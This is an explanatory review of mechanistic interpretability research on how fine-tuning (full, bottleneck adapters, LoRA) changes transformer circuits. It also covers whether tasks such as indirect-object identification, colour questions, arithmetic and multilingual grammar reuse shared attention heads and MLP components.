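# Modular fine-tuning and the reuse of general-purpose circuits across tasks

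## What are circuits, fine-tuning and adapters?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a large amount of general text. They often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it gets better at, for example, following instructions or doing arithmetic. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ordinary tests can show whether the model has improved, but not what changed inside it. The network may have gained new parts that serve only the new task, or fine-tuning may have put existing parts to new use.

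Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs. They trace a behaviour to a small part of the network, called a circuit, and can then compare the circuits of two tasks, or of one task before and after fine-tuning. Most of this work uses open models with at most about 7 billion parameters (individual weights), because the methods need full access to the weights and take more compute on larger models.

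### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network). A head moves information between positions in the text. For example, it can carry the information that a subject is plural forward to the position of its verb. An MLP block works on each position separately. Researchers usually describe circuits in terms of heads and MLP blocks, both of which are called "components".

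The residual stream connects the components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this name for the running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Because layers only add to the stream, a head in the second layer can affect a head in the ninth directly, without intermediate layers relaying its output. A head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can also write to separate parts of the space and never interact.

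A model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge from each node to every later node that could receive its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its 156 components have so many edges because each head has three inputs, each with its own incoming edges. The query and key determine which positions the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies.

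A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, as defined in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper identifies 26 heads in GPT-2 small that account for most of the model's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues define a circuit more strictly, as the *smallest* subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, though in practice hardly anyone proves that a circuit is the smallest. Nodes can also be smaller than components, such as single neurons inside an MLP block or learned features, which are directions in a vector that represent some property of the text. The size of the nodes matters a good deal when judging whether two tasks share any circuitry.

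### How researchers find a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with pairs of inputs. In Hanna and colleagues' example of subject–verb agreement, the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should favour "are" over "is". The corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", differs as little as possible while making "is" the correct verb. A metric, here the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", measures which verb the model favours and by how much.

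In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and saves every component's output. She then runs it on the clean input, but replaces one component's output with the saved one. If this makes the model more likely to predict "is", that component carried information about the subject's number. She repeats this for each component. Because the method traces only the difference between the two inputs, it misses any component that does the same thing for "key" and "keys", such as one that registers that a verb should come next, however much the model depends on it.

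One can also patch in the other direction, from clean to corrupted, and see what restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Corrupting a component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while repairing it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose the output requires both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the first test finds both, but repairing A alone achieves nothing while B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, the first test fails because the intact one compensates for the other. Wang and colleagues found this in a real model, where "backup" heads copy the name when the heads that normally do so are knocked out. The compensation is usually partial (Heimersheim and Nanda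 cite a figure of about 70%), so the test still detects the original component but understates its importance.

Activation patching doesn't show how a component exerts its effect, because changing its output affects everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the effect along chosen routes. The researcher replaces a head's output to one receiver and leaves its output to every other receiver unchanged. Working backwards, she first finds the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths, which lets researchers test a claimed circuit as a falsifiable hypothesis.

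Their test case was induction heads, which many models contain and which continue repeated sequences. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text, the model expects "athan" after a second "N". In the textbook account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses that mark to find what followed last time. In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the paths in this account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss (its prediction error). Adding paths through first-layer heads that look at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%. The two-head account can be correct but incomplete, since about half of the effect remained unexplained even with the added paths and in such a simple model.

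Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more. Most studies that compare circuits across tasks, or before and after fine-tuning, therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of patching. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a quantity inside the model changes. To score an edge, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between a node's corrupted and clean outputs by the gradient of the loss at the receiving node. EAP can score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass.

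The weakness of EAP is that it measures the slope at a single point. If the loss happens to be flat there, the edge scores near zero even when actually corrupting it would do real damage. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

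score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂(input of v), with k running from 1 to m.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, z and z′ are the token vectors of those two inputs, L is the loss, and m is the number of points. Five points were enough in Hanna and colleagues' experiments. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and discards the rest. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

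The averaging helps circuits recover more of the model's behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits that kept 5% of the edges. EAP-IG circuits recovered a median of 90% of the model's behaviour on the kind of data that produced them. Plain EAP circuits recovered less than 30% in 17 of 59 cases, and in four of those they did no better than a model with everything ablated.

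### Ablation, faithfulness and overlap

To ablate a unit is to remove its contribution and see what the model loses. A crude way is to set the unit's output to zero, but the rest of the network may never receive that value in normal use, and the model then breaks for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes the information that varies between texts while keeping what is constant. A third option, used in activation patching, is to substitute the unit's output from a corrupted input.

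Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything *outside* the circuit. Hanna and colleagues normalise it as (c − b′)/(b − b′), where c is the circuit's score on the task metric, b is the full model's score on clean inputs and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. If the full model scores 0.8 on clean inputs and −0.7 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 0.65, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.35/1.5, or 0.9.

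Such scores are hard to compare across studies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any such ablation, including the size of the units, the replacement value and whether to remove nodes or edges. No two of the earlier studies it tabulates made all six choices the same way. What counts as a good score also depends on the aim. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that worsen the full model's performance, which is desirable when the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but not when it is to imitate the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore has a separate metric for each aim.

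A faithful circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Whether the model *needs* it is a further question, because there may be a backup elsewhere. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity by ablating the circuit and comparing the damage with that from ablating a random control set, of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from the rest of the model:

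necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control is important because removing almost any sizeable piece of a network does some harm. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 10% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. Li and Subramani also test for specificity, which means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. A circuit can be highly necessary without having any specificity.

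The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. The index also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's nodes will have an index of about 0.05, and two random selections of half the nodes about 0.33, so interpreting a value requires knowing how much of the model each circuit takes up. A high value also does not establish that both circuits work. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits could share most of their nodes with a reference circuit and still be less faithful than EAP-IG circuits, and they concluded that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness.

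Superposition, in which a vector holds more features than it has dimensions, is a deeper reason for caution about shared components. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. The features lie along directions that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between them does little harm as long as few are active at once. One neuron or head can therefore take part in many unrelated computations, and two tasks may use the same component for different purposes.

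### Full fine-tuning, bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and can change every weight, so it produces a complete new model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as 350 gigabytes. A hundred fine-tuned versions would therefore take up 35 terabytes.

Adapters avoid this by freezing the original model (the base model) and training only a small set of weights. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) puts these weights in two small new layers inside each transformer layer, one after the attention heads and one after the MLP block. Each small layer reduces a vector of d numbers to a much smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original vector. This takes 2md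 + d + m trained parameters, including biases. The weights start near zero, so at first the adapter barely changes its input and the model behaves as it did before. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the language model BERT-large averaged 80.0 with these adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapters required training only 3.6% as many parameters per task as full fine-tuning.

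People now call this design a bottleneck adapter, because "adapter" has come to mean any small trained addition to a frozen model. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, uses the word in that wide sense. Bottleneck adapters slow the model down, since each adds a step that can only run after the previous one finishes, and they are now rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as the standard method for language models.

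LoRA adds no layers. Hu and colleagues take an existing weight matrix W₀, freeze it, and learn a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so training again begins from the unaltered base model. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 entries. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × 4096 numbers in each of A and B, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. After training, the correction can be added to W₀, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Subtracting the correction recovers the base model.

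Because the correction has low rank, it depends on only r directions in the matrix's input, set by A, and changes the output along only r directions, set by B. Each input direction is paired with an output direction to form a channel. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary LoRA with r above 1, the individual channels have no meaning of their own. Replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA, for any invertible matrix M, mixes the channels but leaves the product BA unchanged, so only the correction as a whole is well defined.

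Whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning depends on the set-up. Hu and colleagues reported that it matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, including on GPT-3. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews later studies with less favourable results. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued training on general text. On LLaMA 7B, LoRA matched full fine-tuning with adapters on every linear layer, but not with adapters on only two of the attention matrices.

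### Four things fine-tuning could do

Suppose a base model adds small numbers fairly well and fine-tuning makes it much better. There are four possible explanations. Components that had nothing to do with addition may now form a new module for it, meaning a set of units that does one job and can be removed with little effect on other jobs. The old addition circuit may have become stronger. The same components may still do the work but exchange information along different routes. Or fine-tuning may have added a wrapper, a small learned change that alters when or how the model uses an ability but not the ability itself. In that case, the base model could already add well but seldom did so when asked.

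Full fine-tuning and LoRA neither add nor remove attention heads or MLP blocks, and every possible edge between these components exists before fine-tuning. A "new" node or edge is one that had no appreciable effect on the task before fine-tuning but has one afterwards. Bottleneck adapters do add components, but a separate component need not be a functional module, since it may work entirely by slightly changing how the surrounding circuits behave.

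The four possibilities lead to different expectations.

| Fine-tuning... | Nodes | Edges | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a new module | Components from outside the task's old circuit join it | New edges run mainly into and out of those components | Removing the newcomers destroys the new skill and spares other tasks |
| strengthens an existing circuit | The same, with perhaps a few additions | The same, with larger effects | Removing the old circuit destroys the skill before and after; the old circuit alone still reproduces the behaviour |
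| changes the connections | Mostly the same | Many leave the circuit and many enter it | Removing the components hurts before and after; the old edges alone no longer reproduce the behaviour |
| adds a wrapper | The old circuit whole, plus a few units that govern its use | Unchanged inside the old circuit, changed where it begins or ends | Removing the wrapper restores the old behaviour; removing the old circuit destroys the ability, wrapper or no wrapper |

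Real cases can be mixtures, and strengthening can be hard to distinguish from changed connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that fine-tuning on tasks the base model does badly mostly changes edges, whereas earlier studies of tasks it already did well found that fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms. But a circuit found with EAP-IG consists of the edges that score above some cut-off, so an edge that has only strengthened counts as new if its score rises from just below the cut-off to just above it. Nodes are also bound to look more stable than edges, because a node stays in the circuit as long as a single path through it survives. Edges would therefore change somewhat more than nodes even if the changes were pure noise.

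Circuit discovery is also noisy. EAP-IG finds markedly different circuits when it is run on a new sample of examples from the same source, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce this instability. Different sentence templates for a single task also gave systematically different circuits in work cited by *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). A comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning therefore needs a baseline measure of how much the circuit of one unchanged model varies from sample to sample.

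Ablation is the better guide, but removing a whole LoRA adapter can't show whether it held a new skill, a stronger version of an old one or a wrapper. Removal always restores the base model, because fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged. Researchers can learn more by keeping the adapter running and ablating components of the base model, or by removing only part of the adapter and checking which behaviours disappear.

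## Do different tasks use the same circuits?

Fine-tuning has more to reuse when a trained model's circuits each serve more than one task. The first widely reported component that serves many tasks was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads do more than copy literally and play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Because an induction head uses patterns in the prompt, it can continue sequences unlike any in the training data.

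*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the role of induction heads by ablation, using made-up token sequences that the models had to learn from the prompt. With every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than it had with those heads intact. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm.

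An induction head is only one building block, though. A model could use it everywhere and still have a separate circuit for each task.

### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reuse of a larger structure. They found that the indirect object circuit Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Their example prompt begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and continues "Robert gave a ring to". The model gave the correct name, here "Matthew", a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 examples.

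The circuit finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. Inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the mover heads so that they attend less to "Robert". Mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the output, and "Matthew" is the only other name. A negative mover head, which had the largest effect of any head in the circuit, attends to "Robert" and directly lowers its score.

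The second task, Colored Objects, looks quite different. The prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Here too, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition of "pencil", and mover heads copy the answer. But instead of inhibition heads, the middle step uses content-gatherer heads, which collect information about the object being asked about and direct the mover heads *towards* its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped three of these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

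The comparison uses the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Together, the two circuits contain 32 heads, and they share 25 of these (78%). Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two. The seven unshared heads are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover in the indirect object circuit, and the three content-gatherers in the Colored Objects circuit.

Merullo and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure of 78% overlap because there is no settled rule for which heads belong in a circuit. They also chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the other task's, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a typical pair of tasks overlaps. Li and Subramani found high overlap between unrelated tasks too.

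Other tasks overlapped less. In the "greater than" task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for this task shares almost nothing with the indirect object circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found 18 components for the task, three of which were also in the indirect object circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. These fractions understate the sharing among heads, because nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks and the search on the other two tasks covered only heads. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components, all mover heads, with both of the main tasks.

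The paper's strongest evidence comes from an intervention on the Colored Objects task. The inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the answer to the solved example, and slightly hurt the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

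Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Making it attend to the wrong answers raised accuracy to 78.1% without any other change. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. They could help only if the mover heads responded to them in a task about colours as they do in a task about names. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

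In this experiment, knowledge of how the parts interact in one task correctly predicted what would happen in another, which a count of shared heads can't show. But the researchers had to supply the signal, which required knowing which colours were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the inhibition heads can serve the second task, although the model doesn't use them that way unaided. Merullo and colleagues suspect a timing problem, because the content-gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and information about which object matters may arrive too late for inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

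The two tasks also shared fewer individual heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The tasks had five of these heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten indirect object heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, which would let two tasks use the same method with different heads.

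### One task, different prompts

A general circuit should at least still work when its own task is reworded. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the original circuit in GPT-2 small by adding "Mary was happy" to a sentence about Mary and John. Both names then occur twice, so a method that rules out repeated names should fail. The model still gave the right name about 89% of the time.

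Surprisingly, the circuit did better than the full model, favoring the right name over the wrong one by 2.72 logits, compared with 2.12 in the model. With a third "Mary", the lead was 3.17 in the circuit and 1.23 in the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the practice of testing a circuit by ablating every path outside it. The original circuit has a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original task. With all other paths ablated, those heads received information only about the name that the circuit had to suppress, which in effect identified the wrong answer. A circuit can thus score well on a new task even if the model solves that task differently.

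They then used path patching to see how the model handles the new prompts. The same 26 heads mattered, and all 110 edges of the original circuit remained. Ten further edges carried information about the repeated "Mary" into the same heads, and a third "Mary" added another ten. The enlarged circuits had a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. Since Nainani and colleagues built them by adding edges to the old circuit, the comparison is somewhat biased towards finding reuse, but no other head had a large enough effect to suggest a new mover head.

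Circuits for a broader concept carry over less reliably. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between a person and a thing when completing a sentence. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, but with "blinded" instead of "examined", it calls for a thing. They found a circuit for this choice in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and then changed the task.

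When the sentences were new but the possible answers stayed the same, the old circuits reached at least 91% accuracy in GPT-2 small and Llama, but 70% in Gemma and 33% in Qwen. When the sentences stayed the same but the answers were named people and things, accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. When both changed, it was between 5% and 52%, although the full models still scored 84% to 94%. The models must have used something outside the circuits, even though a person would probably describe all three versions as the same task.

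### Numbers and sequences

Continuing a sequence of months or whole numbers requires finding the next member of an ordered list, even though the words have little in common. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. They spread each sequence across short sentences, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March". They also made corrupted versions by replacing the sequence members with random ones of a similar kind, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4".

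Four heads were important in all three circuits. Removing head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9), for example, reduced performance by 35% on numerals, 28% on number words and 43% on months. Removing the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by over 90% on each task.

Lan and colleagues also examined what the shared parts do. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with the months in order and the numerals jumbled, it linked the months but not the numerals, so it responds to the order, not just the type of word. Head 7.11 appears to carry this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 attends to the latest member of the sequence. The right answer usually emerges only after the MLP block in layer 9. Much of this account is based on where the heads attend, which is weaker evidence than intervening on each step would provide.

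Llama-2-7B has heads with similar roles, and ablating them shows that they matter for arithmetic. Ablating the heads of any one of the three sequence circuits made the model fail at least 92% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it had previously got right. Random ablations caused failure in 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. Because all the test prompts involved mathematics, the result can't rule out that the model needs these heads for nearly everything.

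*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) links circuit sharing to success on individual problems. The researchers gave 2,000 sums to 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each sum appeared in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums in numerals, but only 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

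For each format, the researchers used a gradient method to find the MLP neurons that distinguish a sum such as 44 + 22 from 44 − 22, and took the top 1% as the circuit. They scored neurons by their effect on the answer the model actually gave, whether or not it was correct, because in some formats the model mostly gives wrong answers.

The average Jaccard index with the numeral circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. All three are well above the 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the neurons, and an index of 0.145 means that about a quarter of each circuit is shared. Accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Models with more overlap did better in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the correlation in Italian was not statistically significant.

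de Varda and colleagues then measured how strongly each sum in words engaged the numeral circuit. In English, stronger engagement went with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Sums that barely engaged the circuit were almost always wrong. Strong engagement made success more likely but far from certain, so the method predicts failure better than success. Patching the activations of these neurons confirmed that their causal effect, and not just the gradient estimate, predicts which sums a model solves.

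This is still a correlation across problems, and some feature of a hard sum could both weaken the circuit's engagement and cause the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did for English, and more for Spanish and Italian. The circuit still added some information in all three languages. De Varda and colleagues do not know what computation the shared neurons perform.

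### Sharing across languages

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, ran the indirect object task in English and Chinese on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution in 50 examples per language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, and the main heads had the same roles in both. The correlation between the English indirect object task and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, was 0.48. Some of the similarity between languages therefore probably comes from heads that help with almost any task.

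The past-tense task shows how a model can handle a difference between languages, since English verbs change form in the past tense and Chinese verbs do not. In Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. The model also relied on its MLP blocks for the English endings.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture. The two models had developed very similar circuits for identifying indirect objects, although they shared no training. Similar circuits can therefore arise independently, and two tasks can use the same method without sharing the components that carry it out.

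Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared 29 languages in models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They prompted the models for the present tense of a verb after a given pronoun, patched each attention head to measure its importance, and correlated the heads' importance between languages. The correlations were stronger among languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and ones such as Chinese, whose verbs do not. The prompts had the same structure in every language, so prompt structure alone can't explain the difference. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. Heads that ranked in the top 20 in two languages also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt in both, which suggests that they do similar work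 in each language.

How much languages share also depends on the layer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traced circuits of learned features instead of attention heads. It found that features in the middle layers were used for several languages, while those in early and late layers were more specific to one. A version of GPT-2 trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese had a similar pattern, so the sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English.

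### General and specialised heads

Two larger comparisons from 2026 suggest that a task's circuit often mixes general and specialised parts. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from its prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, after reading that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, a model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. Earlier work had found heads whose ablation reduces this tendency and concluded that these heads mostly differ from one kind of fact to another.

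Zheng and Shi searched for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B using each of 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, colours and types of animal, and then using a mixture of relations. Each search selected 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. On average, the heads from the mixed search worked slightly better than those found for the specific relation. An average of 33 of the 80 heads from a single-relation search were also in the mixed set, compared with about six expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 mixed-search heads were found in at least one of the 19 single-relation searches, but 19 random selections would include about 63 of them.

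However, the heads were not entirely general. A set found using one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. The mixed set also damaged the model's ordinary recall of facts less than the single-relation sets did. A search on one relation seems to find the heads that cause the unwanted copying, but also some that the model needs to answer questions of that kind.

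Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, sorted the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and the two weight matrices of each MLP block by their role in 12 tasks. For each task, they collected gradients over 100 examples, each in five paraphrases, and extracted the main directions in which each component's gradients vary. They counted a component as shared between two tasks only if it was important in both and these directions were similar. This is a stricter test than checking whether the same head appears in two circuits.

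Nine heads qualified as universal, all of them in the first three layers. The more specialised heads were mostly in the last five. To check the groups, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with each group and measured how far this raised the score of the right answer. Some of the results, in logits, were:

| Group of heads | Greater than (2 tasks) | Subject–verb agreement (3 tasks) | Indirect object | Colored Objects | Gender bias |
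|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 universal | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 4.51 |
| 2 for "greater than" | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| 2 for agreement | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 2.20 |
| 6 for indirect objects | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | 0.67 | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The universal heads helped on all 12 tasks, while the "greater than" heads helped on little besides the "greater than" task. But the labels don't always match the tasks the heads help with most. The two agreement heads helped more with gender bias, a task about which pronoun goes with a profession, than with agreement. Perhaps they carry information about nouns in general, not just grammatical number.

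The results for indirect objects differ from what Merullo and colleagues found. In this study, neither the indirect object task nor Colored Objects belonged to any family of tasks, and the heads specific to the indirect object task lowered the score on Colored Objects. The difference in models may explain the disagreement. GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects, which is why Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, and a model that can't do a task may have no working circuit for that task to share with others.

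## Does a shared component mean a shared computation?

Two circuits that each contain a random tenth of Llama-3.2-3B's 700 components will share about seven of their 133 distinct components, so the Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.05. Compared with that, an index of 0.3 between two tasks looks like strong evidence of sharing.

The overlap between circuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 700 components are 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, and MLP blocks appear in most circuits whatever the task. One likely reason is their size. Each layer of this model has 24 heads but a single MLP block of 8,192 neurons, so patching a block usually changes much more of the model's activity than patching a head. The circuits that Li and Subramani found in this model typically contain about 20 MLP blocks and 38 heads. Two random circuits with that mix would share about 14 blocks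 and two heads, which gives an overlap index of 0.17. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, a typical circuit has 22 blocks and two heads, and two random circuits with that mix would have an index of 0.63. A fair baseline should therefore match the mix of component types as well as the size of the circuits.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani asked whether a task's circuit is consistent from one example to the next and whether it is specific to that task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering science questions from the ARC benchmark, whose easy and hard questions counted as separate tasks. The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

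For each task they extracted a separate circuit Cᵢ from each of 1,000 examples, keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit S_P is the set of nodes that appear in at least a fraction P of these. Consistency is then

Reuse@P = the average over examples of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

or the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. (Despite its name, it measures agreement among examples of one task, and not reuse across tasks.) Specificity is measured by a gap:

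specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit.

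They ran everything at two granularities, whole components and single MLP neurons, and with two discovery methods. One was EAP-IG. The other, relevance patching (RelP), also multiplies the difference in a unit's activation by a signal passed backwards through the network, but computes that signal with rules meant to conserve the total attribution from layer to layer. With P set to 50%, the results were:

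| Units and method | Median Reuse@50% | Overlap between tasks | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.38 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | near 0 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | near 0 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

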